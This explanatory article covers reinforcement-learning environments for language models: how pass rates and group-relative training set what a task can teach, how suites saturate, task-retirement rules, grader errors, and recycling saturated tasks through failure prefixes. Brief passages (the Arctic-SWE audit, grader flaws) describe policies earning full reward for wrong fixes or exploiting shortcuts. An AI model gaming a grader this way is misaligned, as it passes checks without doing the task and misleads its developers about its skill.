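# How long reinforcement learning environments stay useful, and what a stolen set is worth

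## What an environment is and how its pass rate sets what a model can learn

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, to teach skills such as programming, mathematics and using office software. The method needs a supply of tasks and somewhere to attempt them. Labs build these in-house or buy them from specialist firms. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on them in the following year.

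A model learns from tasks of this kind only if it sometimes succeeds at them and sometimes fails. Once it has trained enough to stop failing, it can learn little more from them. A weaker model may still learn from the same tasks, so a competitor whose model is less skilled could benefit from a stolen copy.

### A task and its parts

An *environment* is the setting in which a model acts during training. It consists of the actions the model can take and the software or data that respond. For example, a lab might take a code repository at a commit where some of the tests fail, install it in a container with an operating system, and give the model a shell and a file editor. A *task* combines one instruction, such as to fix the bug that an issue report describes, with a grader. The *grader* is the program, rubric or judging model that scores an attempt. In the repository example, it runs the tests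 and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. A lab's *suite* is its whole collection of environments, tasks and graders.

The industry uses the term "environment" more loosely. Barber and Denain found that some people use it for a single container with one task, while others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. For code, the distinction often makes no difference, since setting up a repository takes little effort and each one commonly holds a single task. A clone of a spreadsheet program, by contrast, might support hundreds of tasks.

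The *policy* is the model under training as it stands at a given moment. Its weights change with every update, so the policy at step 300 may fix bugs that the policy at step 10 could not. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. In the repository, a rollout can take dozens of turns, as the policy reads files, runs the tests, edits a function and submits. A *trajectory* is the stored record of a rollout. The *pass rate*, written $p$, is the share of a given policy's rollouts on a task that succeed.

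A pass rate is only as reliable as the grader that produces it. Builders of software tasks usually run a fail-to-pass check, which confirms that the tests fail on the broken code and pass with the reference patch (the known fix). In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on 21,099 public tasks and kept 17,861. They then had a model write plausible wrong fixes from the issue report alone. On 5,351 of the remaining tasks (30%), a wrong fix still earned full reward. A policy can reach a perfect pass rate on tasks like these without learning to fix the bug.

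### One step of group-relative training

A widely used family of algorithms compares several attempts at the same task with each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the best-known member, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). With a pass-or-fail grader, one step goes like this:

1. The current policy makes $G$ rollouts on one task. These form a *group*. *DeepSeekMath* used 64; much later work uses 8 or 16.
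2. The grader gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, either 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each $r_i$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the rollout's advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
5. It updates the weights, making every token of a rollout with positive advantage more likely and every token of a rollout with negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of the change and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep the step small.

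Suppose the policy fixes the bug in 4 of 16 rollouts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update pushes the policy towards what it did in the four successes and away from what it did in the twelve failures.

If all 16 rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 1, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The advantages are also 0 if all 16 fail. In either case, the lab has paid for 16 rollouts that don't change the policy, apart from the effect of the drift penalty. Older methods such as PPO train a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO avoids training this second model by comparing each reward with the group's mean, but this provides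 no training signal when all the rewards are equal.

A *mixed group* of attempts has at least one success and one failure. With a pass-or-fail grader and group-relative scoring, only mixed groups change the policy. If the grader awards partial credit, a group of failures can also change it because their scores can differ, but a group whose scores are all identical still has no effect.

The failure is easy to run into. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes one on a task so far beyond the base model that every rollout failed, and the gradient stayed at zero for 156 steps. An easier starting task got the same setup moving. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had zero gradient at the worst point of training. (SFT is *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate chosen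 trajectories instead of learning from its own scored attempts.)

### Two measures of what a task can contribute

How much does a mixed group move the policy? Write $q$ for the share of successes in the group and $g_i$ for the change in weights that would make rollout $i$ more likely. Leave out the division by the standard deviation for a moment. The group's update is then the average of $(r_i - q)\,g_i$. Successes enter with the factor $1-q$ and make up a share $q$ of the group; failures enter with the factor $-q$ and make up a share $1-q$. So

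$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-q)\,g_i = q(1-q)\left(\bar g_{\text{success}}-\bar g_{\text{failure}}\right),$$

where the bars mark averages over the successes and over the failures. The bracket is the difference between what worked and what did not. The factor in front is the variance of the rewards, and for a policy with pass rate $p$ it lies close to

$$p(1-p).$$

This is the *reward variance*, which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half and falls to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. In *LearnAlign* (2025), $p$ measures how often the policy produces a success to learn from, $1-p$ measures the room left for improvement, and a task needs both.

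Putting the division back turns $q(1-q)$ into its square root, which falls more gradually away from the middle. Researchers differ on whether to divide. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) report in *LILO* that several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's R1-Zero model worked much better without the division, and Liu and colleagues also leave it out. Foster and colleagues add that dividing stops the overall gradient from shrinking at extreme pass rates. This helps less than it might seem to, because a single failure among fifteen successes then has an advantage of −3.9, so much of the gradient's size comes from chance events in one rollout. With or without the division, the useful part of the gradient is largest at middling pass rates and vanishes at 0 and 1.

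The other measure is the chance of getting a mixed group in the first place. If the rollouts are independent, all $G$ succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, which leaves

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate $p$ | Reward variance $p(1-p)$ | Chance of a mixed group, $G=16$ | Chance of a mixed group, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
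| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

With 16 rollouts, a group is more likely than not to be mixed, with both passes and failures, as long as the pass rate is between about 4% and 96%. Reward variance declines much earlier. At a pass rate of 90%, about four in five groups are still mixed, but the variance is nearly two thirds below its peak.

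At a pass rate of 0.02, raising $G$ from 16 to 64 lifts the chance of a mixed group from 0.28 to 0.73, but it takes four times as many rollouts. A lab with four tasks of that difficulty could instead run one group of 16 on each and expect 1.1 mixed groups from the same 64 rollouts. Large groups are therefore worthwhile when suitable tasks are scarcer than computing power.

In real suites, extra attempts also add fewer mixed groups than the formula predicts for any single pass rate. *SWE-growth* (2026) found that the share of mixed groups on software tasks rose from 49.4% with four attempts to 55.3% with eight. If every task had the same pass rate, the share with eight attempts would have been about 74%. The gain was probably smaller because many tasks have pass rates so close to 0 or 1 that a few more attempts make little difference. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) addresses the same kind of spread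 by using a selector that predicts the variability of rewards directly, because a predicted success rate of one half can describe a blend of very easy and very hard questions, few of which would give a mixed group.

### Choosing tasks by pass rate

Labs respond to this arithmetic by filtering and ordering tasks. To filter, they measure the policy's pass rate on each task and train only on tasks whose pass rate falls within some range. To order tasks, a method called curriculum learning, they start with easier ones and raise the difficulty as the policy improves.

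*Learning to Edit IFC Building Models* (2026), which trains a model to edit digital building plans, describes its task filter in detail. Before training, the starting policy attempts every task. The developers discard the tasks it always solves and limit those it never solves to a fifth of the pool. They filter again during training, when each step needs 64 groups of eight rollouts. The software discards any group whose rollouts all earn the same reward and draws new tasks until it has 64 groups with differing rewards.

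Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRIFT* that a pass rate measured from 8 or 16 rollouts can fluctuate even when the model has not changed. With 16 rollouts, the measured pass rate of a task has a standard error of 0.125 if the true rate is 0.5. To reduce this noise, they use a running average over past visits to the task.

The best public evidence on the pass-rate thresholds that commercial developers use comes from Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, newer labs and frontier labs. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One reason is that a task at 0% may be impossible, unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee nevertheless favoured a mix of tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training. On this account, a lab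 might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70% and move on to harder ones.

These thresholds look lopsided compared with the formulas. At a pass rate of 70%, the reward variance is 0.21, which is 84% of the maximum, and a group of 16 is almost certain to contain both successes and failures. At 2%, the variance is less than a tenth as large. A lab that cared only about the next update would keep the 70% task and drop the 2% one. The rule makes sense if the lab looks further ahead, because the 2% task has yet to reach its most productive period, while the 70% task is becoming less useful and takes up rollouts that could go to something harder. It works only if harder tasks are available. The 70% figure rests on one person's remark, so it is a rule of thumb at best.

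Foster and colleagues trace the variance measure, which they call "learnability", to work on other reinforcement learning agents from 2018, 2023 and 2024. They applied it to language models in February 2025. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that when the algorithm leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the improvement from one update has an upper limit proportional to $p(1-p)$. Choosing high-variance questions let their small models match the best accuracy of ordinary training in as little as a third of the steps.

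In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same quantity by considering how far the starting policy is from the best policy it could become if training penalises drift with a weight $\beta$. The distance is zero for a task that the policy always or never solves. For other tasks, they give a lower bound of $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which is also largest at a pass rate of one half. This expression is safer to treat as the leading term of the distance than as a strict lower bound, because for pass rates above one half the next term is negative and the true distance can be slightly smaller.

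Their experiment matters more than the bound. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, sampling a group of 16 rollouts per problem. They kept only groups whose pass rate fell inside a chosen band and replaced the rest to keep the batch full. The model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 20.2% before reinforcement learning and 26.3% after ordinary GRPO, which used no filter. Dropping only the groups whose rollouts all passed or all failed gave 27.3%, and keeping only groups with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 gave 30.1%. Filters that cut off just one end of the range did worse than no filter, at 23.8% to 25.9%.

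Small differences in these results deserve little weight. One of the one-sided filters removed only groups in which every attempt failed, which contribute nothing to training anyway, yet it scored 1.4 points below plain GRPO. A gap of nearly four points is less likely to be due to chance, and a 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 39.6% to 41.8%.

A later result is evidence against treating either measure as learning itself. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter in twelve settings and found that it raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 points. In the five settings where the candidate tasks had average success below one half, the filter made the pool easier, and accuracy rose significantly in four. In the seven where average success was above one half, it made the pool harder, and accuracy rose significantly in none. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) similarly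 reports that its compact model trained more steadily and gained more from tasks with relatively high pass rates than from harder ones.

This doesn't contradict the theory, which sets only an upper limit on improvement. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model to guess a coin flip. The pass rate stays at one half, so the variance is at its maximum, but there is nothing to learn. Low variance is good evidence that a policy can learn little from a task, but a policy may also fail to learn from a high-variance task, or learn a skill that doesn't carry over to anything else.

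### The rise and fall of a task's value

In reinforcement learning, a task's difficulty depends on the policy attempting it, and developers already treat it that way. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate computers, has each model screen the candidate tasks with at least five attempts of its own. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, likewise judges difficulty relative to the model being trained, and looks for tasks on which a group's rewards are neither mostly zero nor mostly full.

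Bae and colleagues showed this relation by saving the batches that their filter chose during a run and testing other versions of the model on them. The policy in training had a pass rate near one half throughout the run. For both the model before training and the finished model, later batches were harder than earlier ones. An outside model with 7 billion parameters had pass rates between those of the two. This also helps explain why their online filter beat filtering in advance, which scored 28.4% at best, because labels made before the run measure difficulty for the starting policy, which training then changes.

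The same holds for whole datasets. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 128 attempts at each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model never failed on 2,455 of them and failed one to seven times on another 2,147. The researchers count both sets, about 61% of the problems, as *saturated tasks*, meaning tasks that the policy solves in nearly every rollout. Their cutoff is 120 successes in 128, the pass rate at which a group of 16 rollouts should contain one failure on average. One of the models that Foster and colleagues trained had about a billion parameters and, even at its best, correctly answered fewer than 25% of MATH's test questions.

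A task's training value rises and then falls over a run. At a pass rate of zero, the repository bug contributes nothing. Once practice on other bugs brings an occasional success, training on the task itself also helps to raise its pass rate. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports that the success rate in a bug-fixing environment with hidden tests rose from about 0.11 to about 0.43 over 60 steps. If every bug had had the average rate, the reward variance would have grown from 0.10 to 0.25, and the tasks would have been more useful for training at the end of the run than at the start. As the pass rate climbs further, the variance falls again. At 0.95 it is about a fifth of its peak, and beyond that, in most groups of 16 attempts, every attempt gets the same result.

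The decline is visible within single training runs. Reflection trained conversational skill by comparing the policy's answers with fixed reference answers from another model. Weak reference answers were saturated from the start, and those from mid-sized models by the end. Foster and colleagues trained a model on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When it neared 95% accuracy on those questions, their method could no longer find enough high-variance ones, and they had to double the pool it searched.

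In a *static environment*, the builders fix the spread of task difficulty in advance, so an improving policy must eventually run out of tasks to learn from. An *adaptive environment* generates harder tasks as the policy improves and may avoid this. How quickly does a suite lose its value for its *owner*, the lab that built it, and can the owner restore that value? If a *rival*, a less capable lab, obtains a copy, does it gain more from the suite than the owner still can?

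## The case that environment suites wear out quickly

On the pessimistic view, a suite begins to lose value once its owner starts training on it, because the model improves while the suite's hardest task stays equally hard. A pass-or-fail task can teach a model only if the model sometimes fails it, and training removes those failures. What the model learns on one task also carries over to similar ones, so tasks it has barely tried get easier too. A suite can age even while nobody is using it, because better pretraining data may give the lab's next model many of the same skills from the start.

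This argument depends mostly on the step about prior knowledge. If only practice wore tasks out, a lab could ration them, but rationing doesn't help if the next model already has the skills the suite teaches. Some people who doubt that selling environments is a lasting business add that once models have a skill, they can produce cheap training data for it, which would leave little reason to pay for an environment that teaches it.

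### Running out of difficulty

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test. Its environments are programs that generate problems at a numbered difficulty level. A higher level means a longer list in the sorting environment and more digits in the multiplication environment. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on each of these, drawing difficulty levels evenly from a fixed range of 0 to 1, 0 to 20 or 0 to 100. During training, they tracked the share of tasks that gave mixed groups.

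When the ceiling on difficulty was low, that share fell to zero. The policy had mastered the hardest problems available, and learning stopped. In the paper's words, "the static environment becomes uninformative for further improvement". Memorisation can't explain this, because the generator kept producing new problems, though none were harder than those the policy had already mastered.

With a high difficulty ceiling, the share of useful problems stayed above zero but well below its level when the same environment's difficulty rose as the model improved, because most of the problems were too hard for the model to learn from. A builder can therefore make a static environment last longer by including much harder problems, but only a small fraction of the problems will be useful at any one time.

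Sorting and multiplication are narrow skills, and few real environments have a single setting for difficulty. The same researchers also trained four models on 256 environments at once, moving each environment up a level whenever the model reached 90% accuracy at its current top level. After 400 steps, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. If the builders had stopped at level 1, the models would have exhausted some of these environments without yet mastering level 0 in others, so the environments in a suite this varied wear out at different times.

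Exhaustion is also gradual, and its first sign is a higher compute bill. Zeng and colleagues trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces uniform groups until the batch is full. If a share $s$ of groups is mixed, the lab must generate $1/s$ groups on average for each one it can use. With 16 rollouts per group, that comes to 1.8 groups at a pass rate of 0.95, 6.7 at 0.99 and 63 at 0.999. At 0.999, the lab generates about 1,000 rollouts to get one usable group, which will usually contain a single failure.

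### A dataset after 20,000 hours

The best large-scale example for this view is ProRL-1.5B-v2, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it for over 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and instruction following. Zeng and colleagues found that another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points. The model still had room to improve, since training on new environments added 3.37 points in about 1,100 hours.

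A cluster of 1,000 chips would get through 20,000 chip-hours in less than a day. Larger models need more computing for each rollout, so a frontier lab would take longer to work through the same problems with the same chips. Even so, a big and varied dataset lasted for an amount of training that a well-equipped lab could repeat many times a year.

However, the 0.49 points measure performance on outside benchmarks, not pass rates on the 136,000 problems. Saturation, meaning that the model now solved nearly all of the problems, is one possible explanation. The problems it still failed may instead have been out of its reach, or it may have kept learning things that didn't carry over to the benchmarks.

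A longer run on fewer problems gives a less bleak picture. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours on Polaris, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They describe progress on a fixed dataset with the curve

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate on held-out problems from the same set after an amount of compute $C$. $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the other 50,000.

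Rearranging the formula gives the share of the gain that is still to come:

$$\frac{1}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B}.$$

In one set of runs, $B$ was about 2 for the finished recipe, ScaleRL. At that value, a tenth of the gain remains to be made when compute reaches three times $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a hundredth at ten times. So the pessimist is right that returns shrink predictably for a given model and dataset.

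Part of what looks like a worn-out dataset is a limit of the model or of the training set-up. When Khatri and colleagues compared recipes, the ceiling for their recipe was 0.61. The model was heading for a plateau at which it would still fail about two in five attempts at problems like the ones it trained on, so it had probably not run out of hard tasks. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised the ceiling, and a larger model had a much higher one.

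### Rules for retiring tasks

Developers who publish their training recipes treat individual tasks as useful for a limited time. Khatri and colleagues track each task's pass rate and permanently drop the task once the rate reaches 0.9. They reason that "once a prompt becomes too easy for a policy, it typically remains easy", an observation they credit to the developers of Polaris. If that is right, a lab loses little by never retesting the tasks it drops.

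The rule raised the fitted ceiling when the researchers added it to an early version of their recipe. Later they tested the finished recipe with one choice undone at a time, in runs of 16,000 hours each. Most of these versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. Repeated runs of a single recipe put the error margin on the ceiling at 0.02. There is therefore better evidence that retiring easy tasks saves computing than that it makes the final model stronger.

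Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, use a lower threshold and permanently remove any task with a pass rate above 0.8. They use groups of eight, so seven successes on one visit are enough to remove a task. A task with a true pass rate of 0.7 has a 26% chance of being removed on any one visit and a 59% chance over three. Their rule must therefore remove a fair number of tasks that the policy still fails quite often.

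They did not test this removal by itself, but they did test a separate filter on which tasks enter the current batch. Using their own training method, which contrasts successes and failures directly, they compared a batch limited to tasks with pass rates of at most 0.5 with one that admitted any task whose rollouts included both successes and failures. The stricter filter raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 58.9% to 63.0%. With DAPO, it made almost no difference (61.5%, against 61.8% for the looser filter). How soon an easy task stops being worth running seems to depend on the algorithm as well as the policy.

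ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra, shows why. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe an algorithm that divides each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In the notation of the previous section, where $q$ is the share of successes, the group's update becomes

$$(1-q)\left(\bar g_{\text{success}}-\bar g_{\text{failure}}\right).$$

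The factor in front now falls linearly as the policy improves. At $q = 0.75$ it is a quarter of its maximum, while the reward variance is still three quarters of its peak. A task that is fairly easy for the policy has therefore lost much more of its weight under this algorithm than under one that only subtracts the mean.

Zyphra's filtering also favored hard tasks. The first stage of reinforcement learning used 84,604 tasks, all with earlier pass rates of 0.75 or lower. Between major stages, Zyphra ran the latest policy on its data again and removed the tasks that were now easiest for it, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved. Zyphra reports a large combined gain from all the stages but no test of the filtering by itself.

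A task retired under these rules may still be useful for training, since at a pass rate of 0.9 most groups of 16 attempts still include both passes and failures. Like the 70% rule of thumb, the thresholds mark when a task becomes less useful than harder ones, which happens before it stops being useful.

### How much of a suite works at any one time

Some tasks are useless to a policy from the start. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to call external software tools, a 3-billion-parameter model on single requests and a 4-billion-parameter model on longer conversations. They first cut their raw data from 63,000 tasks to 2,300 for the single requests and from 23,000 to 2,600 for the conversations. For the single requests, this included removing tasks that were far too easy or too hard for the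 policy. Even after this filtering, only around 20% of tasks gave any training signal.

The wasted share could be large early in training, when the run had had little time to wear out any tasks. This fits the claim that prior knowledge uses up a suite before practice does, but doesn't prove it, because tasks that the policy fails every time also count as wasted, and those may become useful later.

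The tasks in the useful fifth also changed as the policy did. Some tasks that had given mixed results became uniformly solved or uniformly failed, and others moved the opposite way. Solved tasks mostly stayed solved. During most of training, if every rollout on a task succeeded in one pass through the data, the chance that every rollout would succeed in the next pass was above 0.8 for single requests and above 0.9 for conversations. Some of the solved tasks that returned to mixed results probably had a true pass rate slightly below 1 all along. A task with a true pass rate of 0.98 gives eight successes out of eight only 85% of the time, so a new failure doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has become worse at the task.

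Liu and colleagues say they skip recently solved tasks only temporarily, which is milder than the permanent rules. They also save computing by generating a full group of rollouts but updating the policy on only the most contrasting ones. With both changes, training reached comparable performance 1.7 times faster for single requests and 2.6 times faster for conversations. The researchers don't separate the two effects. In their set-up, updating the policy can take three to five times as much computing as generating the rollouts, so skipping solved tasks may account for the smaller part of the speed-up.

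A suite wears out when its tasks stop being useful for training faster than harder ones become useful. The 20% figure measures only the share of tasks that are useful at a given moment. A suite with that share is inefficient to run, but it is not worn out if different tasks keep becoming useful.

An owner might extend a suite's usefulness by focusing training on the tasks a model can still learn from. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, did this with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They put tasks with pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75 into a buffer and prioritized those nearest 0.5. Up to three quarters of each batch came from the buffer. A task had to wait ten steps before it was reused, and could be reused at most 15 times. The policy made new attempts at the task each time.

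At first this worked as the theory predicts. Fewer groups failed uniformly, the average advantage was larger, and accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose faster than in ordinary training. Then progress levelled off, and ordinary training caught up. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused tasks too aggressively and that the model overfitted to a small number of them. If so, a task can stop being useful before its pass rate gets near 1, because the policy is learning little beyond that problem. The evidence for this is thin, because they ran each experiment once and ordinary training also levelled off, though later.

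Baroian and Berger declared their side experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model invalid, because earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even when the rewards are random. In one of these experiments, the model trained on the same 32 tasks at every step and did at least as well as when it had 13,000 to draw on. Taken at face value, this result would suggest that suites barely wear out.

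### When grading errors are most of what is left

Environments also wear out in a way that a count of mixed groups would miss. Washbourne and colleagues report that a coarse grader is good enough while a policy is weak, because the policy makes plenty of real mistakes. Near saturation, small grading errors, incomplete tests and accidental patterns in the answers can dominate the remaining signal.

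A simple model shows how fast this happens. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a share $\varepsilon$ of correct attempts and never passes a wrong one. If the policy's true pass rate is $p$, the share of recorded failures that are really correct attempts is

$$\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p + (1-p)}.$$

For a grader that rejects one correct attempt in a hundred, this gives:

| True pass rate | Share of recorded failures that are grading errors |
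|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

The grader has the same error rate in every row. Only the number of real failures changes, and as it falls, the grader's mistakes make up a larger share of the recorded failures. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a lone failure so much weight that one wrongly rejected answer pushes the policy strongly away from correct behaviour. With this grader and 16 rollouts, even a perfect policy would get mixed groups about 15% of the time, and a filter that discards only uniform groups would let all of them through.

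Dropping tasks at a pass rate of 0.9 removes most of this noise, which may be part of why such rules help. But it doesn't remove tasks with badly broken graders. If a grader rejects 30% of correct answers, the measured pass rate can never settle above 0.7, so the task keeps looking like excellent training material. As sound tasks are retired, defective ones make up a growing share of the suite. Suppose two tasks in a suite of 100 have graders like this. Once the policy has mastered 95% of the sound tasks and the lab has retired them, about five sound tasks remain, and the defective share has risen from 2% to 29%.

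Graders that are too lenient, like many in the *Arctic-SWE* audit, cause the opposite problem, because the lab retires tasks that the policy never learned to do. The suite then looks more worn than it is, and a stricter grader would reveal the failures.

When training stalled, Washbourne and colleagues could usually trace the problem to one of three causes: tasks that had become too easy, tasks that were impossible within the allowed rollout length, or flaws in the grader or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. They drew on experience with one model and gave no count of how often each cause occurred. Still, only the first cause is saturation, so a plateau doesn't necessarily mean the suite is used up.

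### What heavy buying proves

Labs keep buying tasks in enormous numbers, which could mean that the old ones wear out quickly. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the task supplier Mercor, said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from the company.

Labs buy tasks both to replace worn ones and to enlarge their collections, so spending alone doesn't show how quickly tasks wear out. Suppose a lab buys 50,000 tasks a month. If its stock of useful tasks holds steady at 200,000, a quarter of the stock wears out each month. If the stock grows by 50,000 a month, nothing is wearing out. Outsiders can't tell which is happening because they can't see the stock.

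Foody's own explanation is growth. The labs want models that can do everything people do on a computer, so they need tasks that cover every kind of job, application and working situation. A rough calculation shows how far this could go towards explaining the purchases. Foody speaks of 205 domains of work and describes a training run on 1,800 tasks. If each domain needed a set of that size, the total would be 369,000 tasks, or more than seven months of buying at 50,000 a month, without a single task wearing out. (The 1,800 tasks cover more than one kind of work, so the figure is only an order of magnitude.)

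Some demand does look like replacement. Foody says people still have to write most tasks because a useful task must be one the current model can't do reliably, and each new model can do more. Mercor also expects demand to shift from tasks that take a person a few hours towards ones that take 100 or even 1,000 hours. A lab that buys longer tasks for a profession it has already covered probably does so because the shorter ones have become too easy. A record of repeat purchases within one domain would be much better evidence of wear than total spending.

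Foody sells tasks, and both explanations help his business. But some details of the talk are hard to reconcile with very rapid wear. Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers, mostly newer labs. The run on 1,800 tasks used about $500,000 of computing and raised the corporate law score of GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, from 4.7% to 26.6%. The model still missed almost three quarters of the marks, and Foody says Mercor is now repeating many of these runs with a newer model, Kimi K3. Long professional tasks like these may stay useful through several rounds of training that would use up a set of sorting problems.

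## The case that saturated tasks can be made to teach again

The case for recycling old tasks is that a policy with a 97% pass rate still fails occasionally, and group-relative training needs those failures. But at that rate, a group of 16 rollouts contains no failure about 61% of the time, and most of the remaining groups contain only one. If a lab could produce failures whenever it wanted them, the old task would offer as much contrast as a new one, and the lab would save the cost of building a new environment and grader.

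On this view, a saturated task has lost its value only under the usual sampling method. Several research groups have changed the sampling, the rewards or the number of attempts to get some of that value back.

### Restarting from a mistake

Kim and colleagues call their method *failure-prefix conditioning*. The policy starts partway through one of its own wrong answers and has to recover. The method has five steps:

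1. Sample the policy on a saturated task until it produces a wrong rollout.
2. Cut that rollout at nine points, after 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. Each opening piece is a prefix.
3. Have the policy finish the answer 32 times from each prefix, and measure how often it still gets the task right.
4. Keep the prefix whose pass rate is closest to one half.
5. Train as usual, but start every rollout on that task from the question plus the chosen prefix.

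The policy usually still succeeds when it starts from a short prefix, but a long prefix often commits it to the error. At some length in between, the pass rate tends to cross 50%, where reward variance peaks at 0.25. The unmodified task has a pass rate of 97% and a variance of 0.03.

This is practical because the lab can reuse each mistake. At a pass rate of 0.999, ordinary training needs about 1,000 rollouts for every mixed group. With a prefix, the lab runs that many rollouts once to find a mistake, and can then draw many mixed groups from it.

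Measuring the prefixes also gives some protection against grading errors, which make up a growing share of recorded failures near saturation. If the grader rejected a correct answer by accident, the policy will succeed from almost any prefix of it. The task then still produces mostly uniform groups, which wastes compute but does little harm.

### As good as new problems, on one small model

Kim and colleagues tested the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The small model had attempted each of the 7,500 MATH problems 128 times. They recycled the 2,147 problems that it had failed one to seven times, and trained with 16 rollouts per problem. For comparison, they trained the same model on other sets of problems and averaged each version's accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

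| Training problems | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9% |
| 2,147 saturated problems, ordinary training | 40.7% |
| 2,147 saturated problems, failure prefixes | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new problems with pass rates near one half | 44.0% |
| 2,898 unsaturated MATH problems | 41.7% |
| Failure prefixes plus the unsaturated problems | 42.3% |

The model learned almost nothing from the same 2,147 problems in ordinary training, but it learned as much from them as from new problems once it started from its own mistakes. The recycled problems' half-point lead over new problems means little. When Kim and colleagues let the model write longer answers to the new problems, the average score from training on new problems rose to 44.4%. When they counted the prefix towards the length limit, training on the recycled problems gave an average of 44.3%.

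The method doesn't need careful tuning. Aiming for a pass rate of 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5 gave 44.2% and 43.9%. Cutting every wrong rollout at its halfway point, without measuring anything, gave 44.3%. Finding the failures took 3.32 billion generated tokens, and measuring the prefixes took another 1.94 billion, which the halfway cut avoids. Kim and colleagues calculate that a lab could find the failures with 0.64 billion tokens by attempting each problem 16 times, then continuing only on problems where every attempt succeeded and stopping at the first failure.

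A further test suggests that training on failure prefixes taught the model to rely less on earlier steps, including correct ones. On 131 problems, Kim and colleagues had each version of the model continue from the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points for the model trained on failure prefixes, compared with 12.0 for the starting model and 16.9 for the model trained on new problems. But when given the first 30% of a correct answer, the model trained on failure prefixes gained only 12.1 points, while the starting model gained 20.0.

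So recycled and new problems led to similar scores by teaching partly different things, which is a reason to use both. But if recycling mostly teaches a model to recover from mistakes, it may stop helping once the model recovers well, however many old tasks the lab still has.

### Can a lab do it twice?

After 600 training steps on one set of prefixes, another 600 on the same set brought no further improvement. Kim and colleagues then collected new failures from the improved model and found 2,124 problems that it failed one to seven times in 128 attempts, almost as many as before. Training for another 600 steps on prefixes from these failures raised the best average from 44.5% to 45.0%.

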